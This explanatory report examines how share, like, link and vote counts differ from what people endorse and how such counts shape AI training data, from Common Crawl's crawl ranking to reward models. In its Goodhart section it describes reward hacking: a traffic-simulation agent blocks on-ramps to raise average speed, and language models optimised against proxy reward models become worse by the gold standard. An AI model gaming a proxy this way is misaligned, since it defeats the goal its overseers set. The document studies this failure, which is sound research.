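# Spread and approval in the signals used to train AI

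## Spread, approval and endorsement, and how counts of them reach a model

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from many examples. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train their models on trillions of words, many of them from the public web. They then shape the models' answers with further examples, ratings and automatic checks. Popularity can enter this process in several ways. A developer may keep web pages that many people linked to. A text that thousands of sites copied may appear thousands of times in the training data. Training may reward answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. In each case a count is used as a stand-in for value, but people do not always value what they share or react to.

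### Propagation, approval and endorsement

A propagation metric measures how far something spread or how often people chose it, by counting shares, copies, links and return visits. An approval metric counts favourable reactions given in the moment, such as likes, upvotes and hearts. Endorsement is what people say, on reflection, they value or want more of. The three can differ for the same person. Someone might repost an infuriating headline and like a cousin's holiday photo out of politeness, but tell an interviewer that she wants more careful reporting about her town.

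Platforms collect counts of spread and approval as a by-product of use. Endorsement costs money to collect because somebody has to ask for it, which is probably the main reason the cheaper counts are so often used in its place. Research on social media tends to group shares and likes together. *Beyond Likes* (2025), for example, classes likes, shares, retweets and view counts as "engagement metrics", and notes that scholars increasingly dispute the assumption that more engagement means more value. Keeping shares and likes separate matters because they can differ from each other as well as from endorsement. Rathje and Van Bavel's research review, *The Psychology of Virality*, describes a "paradox of virality", the finding that widely shared content is often not widely liked.

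Economists have an older version of this dispute, over whether to trust revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, or stated preferences, which are taken from what they say. Those who trust behaviour argue that people may not know their own preferences or may not admit to them. Rathje and Van Bavel give the counterexample of smokers, 70% of whom say they would like to quit. Addiction is a better explanation for why they keep smoking than a hidden preference for it.

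*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) turns this into a formal model of a platform that wants to maximise what users get out of it but can observe only their engagement. Users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want, and some have long sessions but gain almost nothing. Whether higher engagement makes users happier or less happy depends on how the content changes, so even a well-meaning platform can't tell from engagement alone. One also can't assume that real platforms mean well. The young adults who took part in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought that engagement metrics persist because they suit platforms' incentives, not because they reflect users' values.

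Stated preferences can be inaccurate, because people give interviewers answers that sound respectable. But endorsement is a separate measurement from likes, so a developer who wants to know what people endorse cannot assume that a like count shows it.

### A raw count is exposure times a rate

People can only react to what they see, so the number of likes on a post is the number of people who saw it (its exposure) multiplied by the share of them who liked it.

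| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Likes | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Reposts | 8,000 | 400 |
| Likes per view | 1% | 8% |
| Reposts per view | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Likes per repost | 1.25 | 10 |

Post A got 2.5 times as many likes as Post B because it had 20 times the audience, though its viewers liked it at only an eighth of the rate. It got more reposts only because more people saw it, since viewers reposted both posts at the same rate. Sorting by likes per view instead of total likes would put B first.

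Outsiders often cannot see view counts. Dividing likes by reposts partly makes up for this, because exposure affects both numbers and cancels out. Rathje and Van Bavel describe a study in which hostile tweets got more likes than others but fewer likes per retweet, and in which a lower ratio went with more disapproval from human judges. But the ratio also drops when people are more eager to repost something, whatever they think of it.

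A rate still doesn't measure endorsement, because it depends on who saw the post. Post B's 50,000 viewers may be mostly followers of its author, in which case we can infer little from the 8% about how a million strangers would have reacted. Early reactions can also affect who sees a post later. Reposts create new viewers, and ranking algorithms show people what they are likely to engage with, so an early burst of reactions can bring in the audience that produces the later ones. Statistical methods can correct for some of this, given data on who saw what.

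### How much selection on a score gains or loses

If a developer ranks a pool of documents by some score and keeps the top tenth, how much better is the average remaining document, as people would judge it on reflection?

Animal breeders face the same problem when they breed only from the best milkers, and their standard answer is a number called the selection intensity, i. Groen Kennisnet's *Selected proportion and selection intensity*, from a Dutch online text on breeding, defines i as how far the average of the selected group lies above the average of the whole population, in standard deviations of the trait. For a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, i depends only on q, the share kept. The table in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix* gives an i of 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.665 for the top 1%.

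Those figures describe the score. To get to endorsement, measure both in standard deviations from their averages and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r. A document whose score is s then has an expected endorsement of r × s. Averaging over the documents kept gives

gain in mean endorsement = r × i(q).

| Correlation between score and endorsement | Keep top 10% | Keep top 1% |
|---|---|---|
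| r = 0.3 | +0.53 | +0.80 |
| r = −0.2 | −0.35 | −0.53 |

With a correlation of r = 0.3, keeping the top tenth moves the average document to about the 70th percentile of the original pool, and keeping the top hundredth moves it to about the 79th, a useful gain from a weak signal. With r = −0.2, the same filters lower it to roughly the 36th and 30th percentiles. A stricter filter magnifies the effect in either direction, and the developer cannot tell from the score alone whether the correlation is positive or negative.

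Exposure directly affects r. Raw counts are very skewed, so the normal assumption suits their logarithms better, and the log of a count is log exposure plus log rate. Suppose log rate has a correlation of 0.6 with endorsement, while log exposure is independent of both and has three times the standard deviation of log rate. The correlation between log count and endorsement is then 0.6/√10, or about 0.19. If log exposure instead has a correlation of −0.2 with endorsement, because divisive posts spread further, the contributions of exposure and rate cancel exactly and r is zero. These inputs are made up, but they show that a raw count can be worthless as a measure of endorsement even when the reaction rate is informative.

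### What happens when the score becomes a target

The formula assumes a fixed r for an existing pool, but training a model to raise the score produces new text, for which r may not hold. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

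*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four Goodhart mechanisms, from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the score is an imperfect guide to the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal kind, optimisation leads to conditions where the old correlation between score and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, the two are correlated but the score doesn't cause the goal, so raising the score leaves the goal unchanged. In the adversarial kind, other people learn what raises the score and manufacture it.

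Regressional Goodhart is the mild form of Goodhart's law. If a score equals true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of score brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true value. That fraction is the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the score, which equals r², the square of the correlation between them. At r = 0.3 the fraction is only 0.09, but it is never negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves a related result for normal variables whose errors may depend on the goal. As long as the goal varies more than the error does, pushing the score up without limit also pushes the goal up without limit, even though the correlation between them among the selected items shrinks to zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this correlation shrinks extremely slowly when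 the errors are normal.

So noise of this kind cannot explain a fall in the true score, such as the one Gao and colleagues observed. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of a human judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller models on those labels to imitate its judgments. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning (repeatedly adjusting a model towards outputs that earn reward) or by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The gold model's score rose at first and later declined. For the sampling method it followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the outputs have moved from the starting model's and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and further optimisation makes the answers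 worse by the gold model's standard while the imitation's score keeps climbing.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the clearest account of why. A designer picks a proxy score because it tracks the goal on ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good sign of short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. A program that controlled a few of the cars and was rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in ordinary driving did not cover it. The same thing happened with language models, whose median true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 after unrestrained training on the proxy. With a penalty for straying from the starting model, it rose to 16.81 or 16.94, depending on the type of penalty.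 The "true" reward came from a larger model, as in Gao's experiment, so these numbers show the mechanism but do not measure the size of the effect on people.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller: the allowed drift from the starting model, or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They compare the problem to picking the best of many normal variables using noisy information, which is close to the breeder's problem. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Those comparisons also came from the gold standard itself, whereas collecting more likes gives a more exact measure of what people like, which may not be what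 they endorse.

### Where counts can enter training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of openly released models from a university in Abu Dhabi, puts its largest model's pretraining at 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. Nobody can read that much, so developers filter it automatically. Popularity counts can affect which pages are kept if the filter uses links or votes, or if developers train a quality classifier (a model that scores pages so that only the better ones are kept) on pages that were popular. Popularity can also have an effect through repetition, because a widely copied text counts many times unless the developer removes the duplicates (deduplication).

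The base model that pretraining produces is generally not yet suited to practical applications, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In post-training, developers adapt it with examples of the behaviour they want and often with rewards. This stage often uses orders of magnitude less data than pretraining, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), so individual signals can have more influence. Post-training does not have to use popularity as a signal. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team trained separate experts in five areas, including search and scientific reasoning, and used a verifier to score whether each attempt had succeeded. Developers use votes and likes where success is hard to check, as with tone, advice or humour.

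For such cases developers use a reward model, which learns to predict how people will rate an output and whose score then becomes the training target. It is usually trained on pairs of answers, each marked with the one a person preferred. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic pays workers to make this kind of selection. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts score differences into probabilities. In its simplest form, a one-point lead means that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%. Paired comparison has an advantage over public counts because the rater sees both answers, which gives them equal exposure. This advantage disappears when a developer builds the pairs from public vote totals. Thumbs-up buttons and return visits have another problem, since they record only the reactions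 of people who chose to click or come back.

Synthetic data is training text that a model produced. The K2-Horizon team made roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining. OpenAI used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to generate some of the data for a later model, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Which outputs are kept can depend on a count. The developer may keep only those that a reward model scores highly, or web users may share only some of the outputs they get, and a crawler then collects what they posted.

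AI developers already use the kinds of data that all of these routes require. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of training text and name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among their sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used in reinforcement learning and states that the company may train on chats when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise allows it. OpenAI may use people's interactions with ChatGPT, depending on their settings. Meta trains on public Instagram and Facebook posts and on people's interactions with its AI features.

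It is much harder to find out how much weight any developer gives to popularity. European Union rules require developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must disclose whether they trained on user interactions and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped (smaller firms may list fewer). In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, reviewed 38 of these summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl did not say which version.

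## Evidence that people share what they do not approve of

Nearly all the direct evidence on how share and like counts relate to endorsement comes from social media, where researchers can see what people shared and then ask people what they think of it. Most of this evidence concerns American politics on Facebook and Twitter (now X).

### What people say should spread

*People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (2023) reports a survey of 511 Americans, matched to the US population by age, gender and race or ethnicity. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that various kinds of content go viral and that each kind should. They thought that divisive posts, moral outrage, negativity and misinformation were all likely to go viral but should not. They thought that accurate, nuanced and educational content was unlikely to go viral but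 should. Political orientation, social media use and demographics made little difference.

The respondents were right about what spreads, at least in politics. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that this effect was much stronger than that of emotional language. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that in part of that research, each word referring to the other side raised the odds of a share by 65% to 180%.

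The survey is weaker evidence about what people approve of. "Accurate" and "educational" are words of praise, and hardly anyone will tell a researcher that misinformation should go viral. Respondents also judged categories of content rather than individual posts. Someone can object to moral outrage in general and still enjoy most of the outraged posts she sees because she thinks they are justified. Studies that collected opinions of particular posts are more informative.

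### Hostile tweets get more likes and less approval

In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) analysed 1.3 million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2009 and 2019. They scored each tweet with Perspective API, a Google program that estimates the probability, from 0 to 100, that a reader would find a text rude or disrespectful. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.63. Retweets and likes both rose with incivility. In the fitted model, a tweet scoring 100 got 10 times as many retweets and 8 times as many likes as a tweet scoring 0. Both endpoints are extrapolations, since the average tweet scored about 13 and the paper's examples of highly uncivil tweets scored between 45 and 49.

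Frimer and colleagues found that politicians' uncivil tweets got more likes than their civil ones. But when people judged the tweets away from the platform, the more likes a tweet had received, the less the judges liked it. Uncivil tweets also got fewer likes per retweet, and this ratio rose with the judges' approval. The researchers attributed the extra likes to the larger audience that retweets brought.

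The gap in likes per retweet between the most uncivil tweets and civil ones seems to have grown. In 2009, the most uncivil tweets got about twice the retweets of civil ones and 1.3 times the likes. By 2019, they got nearly 15 times the retweets and nearly 8 times the likes. These figures suggest that the most uncivil tweets had about two-thirds as many likes per retweet as civil ones in 2009, and about half as many in 2019.

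In a supplementary study, the same team found that people retweeted uncivil tweets for entertainment, not because they morally approved of them. Matthew Feinberg, a member of the team, wrote about related research for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists. He wrote that people find politicians' incivility distasteful and don't want to hear more from those politicians, even when it catches their attention.

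Likes per retweet is an imperfect measure of approval because it also varies with the subject. Sekimoto, Seki and colleagues (2020), in *The metrics of keywords to understand the difference between Retweet and Like*, matched Japanese tweets from 2017 to the news articles they linked to. The median tweet about politics had 41 retweets and 30 likes, or about 0.7 likes per retweet, while the median tweet about entertainment had 43 retweets and 90 likes, or about 2.1. Nobody asked these readers what they approved of, but the lower ratio probably doesn't mean they disapproved of political news as such. They may retweet it because they think other people should know about it. A developer who ranked a mixed pool of text by likes per repost would therefore tend to place entertainment news above political news. The ratio is safer for comparing similar items, as Frimer and colleagues did with politicians'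 tweets.

Heltzel and Laurin (2024), in *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of*, found the same discrepancy without using a ratio. Among 6,135 tweets by US senators, those that dismissed opponents got more likes and more retweets than those that engaged with opponents constructively. But when the researchers asked 856 people about senators' tweets, the broader public, if anything, preferred the constructive ones. The safest reading is that the public lacked the preference for dismissive tweets that the counts suggested. Likes were misleading here as well as retweets, so a developer could not have fixed the problem by switching from retweets, a measure of spread, to likes, a supposed measure of approval.

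### Sharing without reading

Some people share a text without judging it. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2025) studied more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that about 75% of shares came from people who had not clicked on the link. According to Penn State, where several of the researchers work, the data came from Facebook's parent company through a research consortium and covered links shared more than 100 times. Partisans shared without clicking more often than politically neutral users, especially when the content matched their politics.

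The sample also included 2,969 links to false content. Facebook users shared these more than 41 million times without clicking on them. Conservatives accounted for 77% of those shares and liberals for 14%. The researchers think this is probably because at least three-quarters of the false links came from conservative news sites.

The 75% figure may overstate how many people shared something they hadn't read. Facebook's click data don't record whether someone had already read the article on a newspaper's own site. The minimum of 100 shares also leaves out links that only a few friends exchanged, perhaps with more care. But even if half of the people who shared without clicking had read the article elsewhere, more than a third of all shares would still have been of unread articles.

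Sharing an article without reading it isn't a sign of disapproval either. The person may well have approved of the headline and blurb, the only parts they saw. This makes share counts a problematic way to select articles, because these shares reflect reactions to the headline and blurb rather than to the full text.

### How feeds turn reactions into exposure

A social media feed usually has far more posts available than a user will read, so an algorithm has to choose. X and many other platforms use a model to predict how likely this particular user is to take each of several actions on a post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

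score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. When Twitter published part of its code in 2023, CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, drew attention to the weights in a file released with it. A retweet counted as much as two likes, a reply as much as 54, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to as much as 150. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", also had a high weight. It added that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it.

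X still uses a weighted sum, though the details have changed. The code it released in January 2026 predicted 15 kinds of action, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose unnamed writer used AI to go through what appears to be a later version, counts about sixty. It lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. A reply is therefore worth 10 likes in this version, much less than in 2023.

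These weights apply to predicted probabilities and not to reactions that have already happened, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some people concluded from the code. Reports are rare, and without a large weight they would hardly affect the score. A made-up example shows how the terms interact:

| | Pleasant post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 4% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.2% | 1% |
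| Chance of a report | 0 | 0.01% |
| Score | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The provocative post ranks higher although the user is half as likely to like it. If the chance of a report doubled to 0.02%, the provocative post's score would fall to 0.013 and the pleasant post would rank higher. So weights like these need not favour hostility, and the ranking depends heavily on how often people report or block what they dislike. Yet none of the 15 actions that PPC Land lists distinguishes an approving reply from a furious one.

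Facebook announced, under the slogan "Bringing People Closer Together", that its feed would give more importance to "deeper" engagement such as comments and reactions. Researchers quoted in PsyPost's article on the out-group study said that posts about political opponents were particularly good at producing both, especially the "angry" reaction, which was the most common reaction in their data. A count of all reactions on Facebook therefore includes many "angry" ones.

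Like and retweet counts also affect what people write. Frimer and colleagues found that the average incivility score of congressional tweets rose from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019. After periods in which a politician's rude tweets had done unusually well, their next 50 tweets tended to be ruder. Controlling for the growing reward in likes removed 74% of the rise, and controlling for retweets removed all of it. This evidence is observational. Incivility also rose among ordinary Twitter users, but that did not account for the rise among politicians. The team found no similar increase in speeches on the floor of Congress. If politicians did learn from the counts, text from platforms like Twitter reflects years of selection before any AI developer collects it.

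### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's algorithm shows people what they say they want. They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed as a baseline, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking.

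The participants then read both sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged what emotions the author was expressing, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. They also answered further questions about political tweets. The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
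|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The third row covers hostility from either political side towards the other. Readers also felt more of every emotion the researchers asked about, including happiness (+0.12), though anger increased much more than the others. The algorithm therefore seems to have favoured emotional tweets in general.

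This audit shows that engagement ranking gives users political tweets they don't want. People often cite it as proof of the same for all tweets, but participants slightly preferred the algorithm's overall selection, by so little that the ranking barely improved on showing the latest posts. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so the extra time was a poor sign that they were seeing more of what they wanted.

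Applied to these results, the selection formula, gain = r × i, gives a very rough estimate of the correlation r for Twitter's algorithm. If the algorithm had kept the top 1% of a pool, a gain of 0.06 would imply a correlation of about 0.02, and the political result would imply about −0.07. The true correlations could well be higher. Users had already chosen whom to follow, so the comparison tweets were probably better than a random draw from everything the algorithm could pick. But only a large correction would make either correlation strongly positive.

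The audit has other limits. It captured each feed at one moment and covered only the top ten tweets. The participants came from a paid online survey site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Rating about twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. The researchers checked the judgments about the tweets themselves by asking GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the same questions, and got similar results. They couldn't use GPT-4 to check whether a person wants to see a tweet. X has also changed its weights and its prediction model since February 2023, so the effects may be larger or smaller today.

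### Why people spread what they say they dislike

Heltzel and Laurin found that ordinary users admitted they too would reward dismissive posts more, despite disapproving of them. This is evidence against the explanation that people enjoy hostile content and are embarrassed to say so, because people hiding that taste from researchers would be unlikely to admit acting on it. The extra time that people spent on Twitter's algorithmic feed does fit that explanation.

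Rathje and Van Bavel describe field experiments in which people unfollowed hyperpartisan influencers. Afterward, they felt better about their feeds and less hostile to the other party, and they engaged with the platform as much as before. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how much users liked and shared. If people had badly wanted hostile content, they should have missed it more. These results don't exclude a mild taste for it, since other posts may have taken its place.

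Another explanation is that people share to impress or please their followers. Rathje and Van Bavel report that people became worse at telling true headlines from false ones after thinking about whether members of their own party would like the story. People also pay attention to more politically varied information than they share. Both findings fit the Facebook study, in which users were most likely to forward an unread link when it agreed with their politics. But the same review also cites evidence that people are more likely to share positive news than to read it privately, perhaps because sharing it makes them look good. So social incentives can explain why people share things that don't match their private tastes, but whether those things are nastier or nicer probably depends on the audience.

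A third possibility is that the people who share and the people who disapprove are mostly different people. Rathje and Van Bavel cite an estimate that about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation on the site. At those figures, the average member of that group shares about 4,000 times as much misinformation as the average user outside it. The estimate covers only misinformation, and ordinary sharing is probably less concentrated. Heltzel and Laurin found a similar pattern for political tweets in a study of 323 people. Users who often react to politicians' tweets are an unrepresentative minority, and unlike most people they prefer the dismissive ones. These users share what they approve of, so the gap between sharing and approval appears only when someone treats the total as a measure of public opinion.

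Limiting how much any one account can add to the total would be a fairly easy remedy if heavy sharers were the only cause. But ordinary users admit that they would also reward dismissive posts, which suggests that a count giving everyone an equal say would still favour posts that most people disapprove of, though perhaps by less. None of these studies measures how much of the gap each cause accounts for.

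### Where the gap is smaller

Rathje and Van Bavel list studies outside politics in which people were more likely to share positive New York Times articles, advertisements, science findings and tweets about archaeology. In the Association for Psychological Science podcast episode *Guilty as Charged*, Rathje described it as a limitation that most research on virality has looked at political settings. Much of the text that AI developers want, such as explanations of physics or instructions for fixing a bicycle, is very different from political tweets. Popularity may well be a mildly useful signal for such text, but these studies don't test that.

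Even so, the positive content that spreads well tends to be exciting. When Rathje and Van Bavel sorted the main studies by type of emotion, they found none in which calm, pleasant content was the most likely to spread. McDuff and Berger (2019), in *Do Facial Expressions Predict Ad Sharing?*, used webcams to record 2,106 people in five countries as each watched ten of 230 video advertisements. Software coded the viewers' facial movements, and after each advertisement the viewers said how likely they would be to share it. Smiles went with more willingness to share, and so did wrinkled noses, which often signal disgust. Lowered lip corners, which are associated with sadness, went with less. Disgust isn't the same as disapproval, since people can find something both revolting and very funny, but the result does show that sharing can follow from an unpleasant reaction outside politics.

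The political findings may also be partly specific to the United States. PsyPost reported on a study of political communities on Twitter in Spain, where positive messages about people's own party spread better than negative messages about other parties, even within the more radical groups. Rathje and Van Bavel cite research in which excited positive emotion was more contagious among Japanese users and excited negative emotion was more contagious among Americans.

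Likes and shares often rise together, as they did for both the congressional tweets and the senators' tweets. This is weak evidence that people approve of what they share, because a larger audience raises both counts. For the same reason, a developer who added likes to a filter that already used shares might gain little new information.

Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues built an alternative feed for each participant from the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than Twitter's selection, and more happiness. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the participant's political opponents. Attacks on the participant's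 own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

So people do endorse some hostility, as long as it is aimed at their opponents. This also makes it less likely that the participants were only giving respectable answers. By contrast, earlier research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found that ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own group when groups were defined by race or religion. People may be more willing to endorse a political bias than a racial one.

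The small pool of tweets could explain part of the result, since Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of them and civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. The researchers also tried a version that broke ties between tweets with the same rating by favoring the less hostile one. Having only three possible ratings for about twenty tweets made many ties inevitable, and this change greatly reduced the hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

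## How links and votes decide which web pages enter pretraining data

Links between websites affect which pages a crawler downloads, and votes on Reddit, a discussion site where users post and vote on links and comments, have affected which of those pages developers keep. Share and like counts on Facebook or X matter less and probably have little effect on what enters most pretraining datasets, because Common Crawl's crawler cannot reach much of social media.

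### How Common Crawl chooses what to fetch

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and collects the links on them, but it can't follow every link. Nagel (2023), the main crawl engineer at the web archive Common Crawl, reports in a slide deck that a monthly crawl captured about 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. Until 2012, Common Crawl ranked pages by PageRank, a measure from Google's founders in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that many others link to. It then relied for some years on lists that a search engine donated, and since 2017 it has used a measure called harmonic centrality.

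Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, recommended harmonic centrality as a general-purpose measure of how central a point in a network is. For a site x, it is

H(x) = sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other sites y,

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. Suppose that site A has links from 200 obscure sites that nobody links to, while site B has a single link from a hub to which 10,000 other sites link. Site A scores 200 and site B scores 5,001. A high score shows that a site is easy to reach from the rest of the web. It doesn't show that the people who made the links approved of the site, since people also link to things they are criticising.

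The ranking sets a quota for each domain. In 2022, Common Crawl allowed up to 35 million addresses from a top domain and about 1,000 from one at the bottom. Mozilla Foundation (2024) reports, from interviews with staff, that top sites such as Wikipedia appear in every crawl, while lower-ranked sites may be missing from some. Developers usually combine several crawls, so a well-linked site has more chances to enter the data, and its pages appear more times unless someone removes the duplicates.

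Common Crawl preferred harmonic centrality to PageRank because link spam distorts it less, but it is not immune. In October 2017 the crawler downloaded 56 million pages from 70,000 domains in a spam cluster, 1.5% of that crawl. Owners of legitimate sites now have a reason to raise their scores too. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking* (Burns, 2026), a post on Common Crawl's own blog, reports that search marketers track their domains' centrality, hoping to appear more often in training data. If they learn to raise it, centrality will become a worse guide to what people link to of their own accord, which would be a case of adversarial Goodhart.

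### Well-linked pages are not much better for training

*Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) simulated several crawlers on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. One crawler fetched the pages with the most incoming links first, and another fetched pages at random. The researchers' own crawler, also called Craw4LLM, prioritized pages that scored highly on a quality classifier from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024), an open project for comparing training datasets. For each crawler, the researchers trained a small model on 20 million of the fetched pages and tested it on 23 tasks. The table gives each model's average score as a percentage of the score of a model trained on pages from the top-scoring tenth of the whole collection.

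| What the crawler fetched first | Fetched 20 million pages, used all | Fetched 40 million, used the best half |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with the most links | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| Random pages | 78.1% | 87.7% |
| Pages with the highest classifier scores | 95.3% | – |

Choosing pages by their number of links was worse than choosing at random. Yu and colleagues did find that links carry some information, because pages with high classifier scores tend to link to other high-scoring pages. The content of the linking page seems to be a better guide than the number of links.

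The simulation can't show how much centrality helps against spam, because a search engine's index already leaves out a lot of junk. It also doesn't compare popularity with a signal independent of it, because the winning classifier had learned partly from Reddit votes.

Yu and colleagues counted incoming links, a simpler measure than the harmonic centrality Common Crawl uses. Ostendorff (2026) tested harmonic centrality in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, using ten classifiers as alternative definitions of a good page. When the crawler could fetch only 10% of the pages, visiting the most central sites first collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many good pages as visiting sites in random order. With perfect knowledge of each site, it would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. In the real crawl of early 2024, there was almost no correlation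 (−0.08) between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a site and the share of its pages that passed a quality filter. Ostendorff estimates that Common Crawl already had the addresses of about 58 million good pages that it didn't fetch, many of them on news sites and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones.

Ostendorff also compared centrality with the scores from DCLM's classifier and found a correlation of −0.083 across all sites. Part of this negative correlation comes from language, so it doesn't show that popular sites are bad. The classifier was trained on English text, yet it gives non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites a median of 0.0005, a gap that is unlikely to reflect a real difference in quality. Among English sites alone, the correlation is positive, at 0.064. By the selection formula, keeping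 the most central tenth of those sites would raise the average score by about 0.11 standard deviations.

Links may be more useful for distinguishing kinds of text than for ranking text. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) scored sites by how often they lie on the shortest path between two other sites. Text from central sites improved a model's symbolic reasoning, while text from peripheral sites improved its scientific knowledge and common sense. An equal mixture of the two averaged 41.4%, against 39.8% for a random sample. Ranking by a measure similar to PageRank gave no improvement. In *DataComp-LM*, keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank lowered the average score from 27.5 to 26.1.

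### WebText and the three-karma threshold

Votes began to influence the choice of pretraining data with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on WebText, a dataset of millions of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as they describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, they took every link posted to Reddit up to December 2017 with a score (karma) of at least 3, then removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages and non-English text. They treated the score as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

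Three karma is a low threshold, because a Reddit post starts with one point from its own author and so needed only two net upvotes from other people. The threshold mainly selected pages that somebody had posted and that readers had not ignored or voted down. It also favored pages with more exposure, since two upvotes are easier to get in a forum with a million readers than in one with fifty. Reddit users can also vote on a link without opening it. If they behave like the Facebook users who shared unread articles, many of them voted based on the headline alone.

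In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that 1% of the roughly 311,000 domains in an open reconstruction of WebText supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian were the largest sources, with about 1.5% each, and the links tended to come from Reddit's busiest forums, including those on politics and world news. The voters were also unrepresentative of the public. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% were liberal while 19% were conservative.

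### How a classifier extends votes to the whole web

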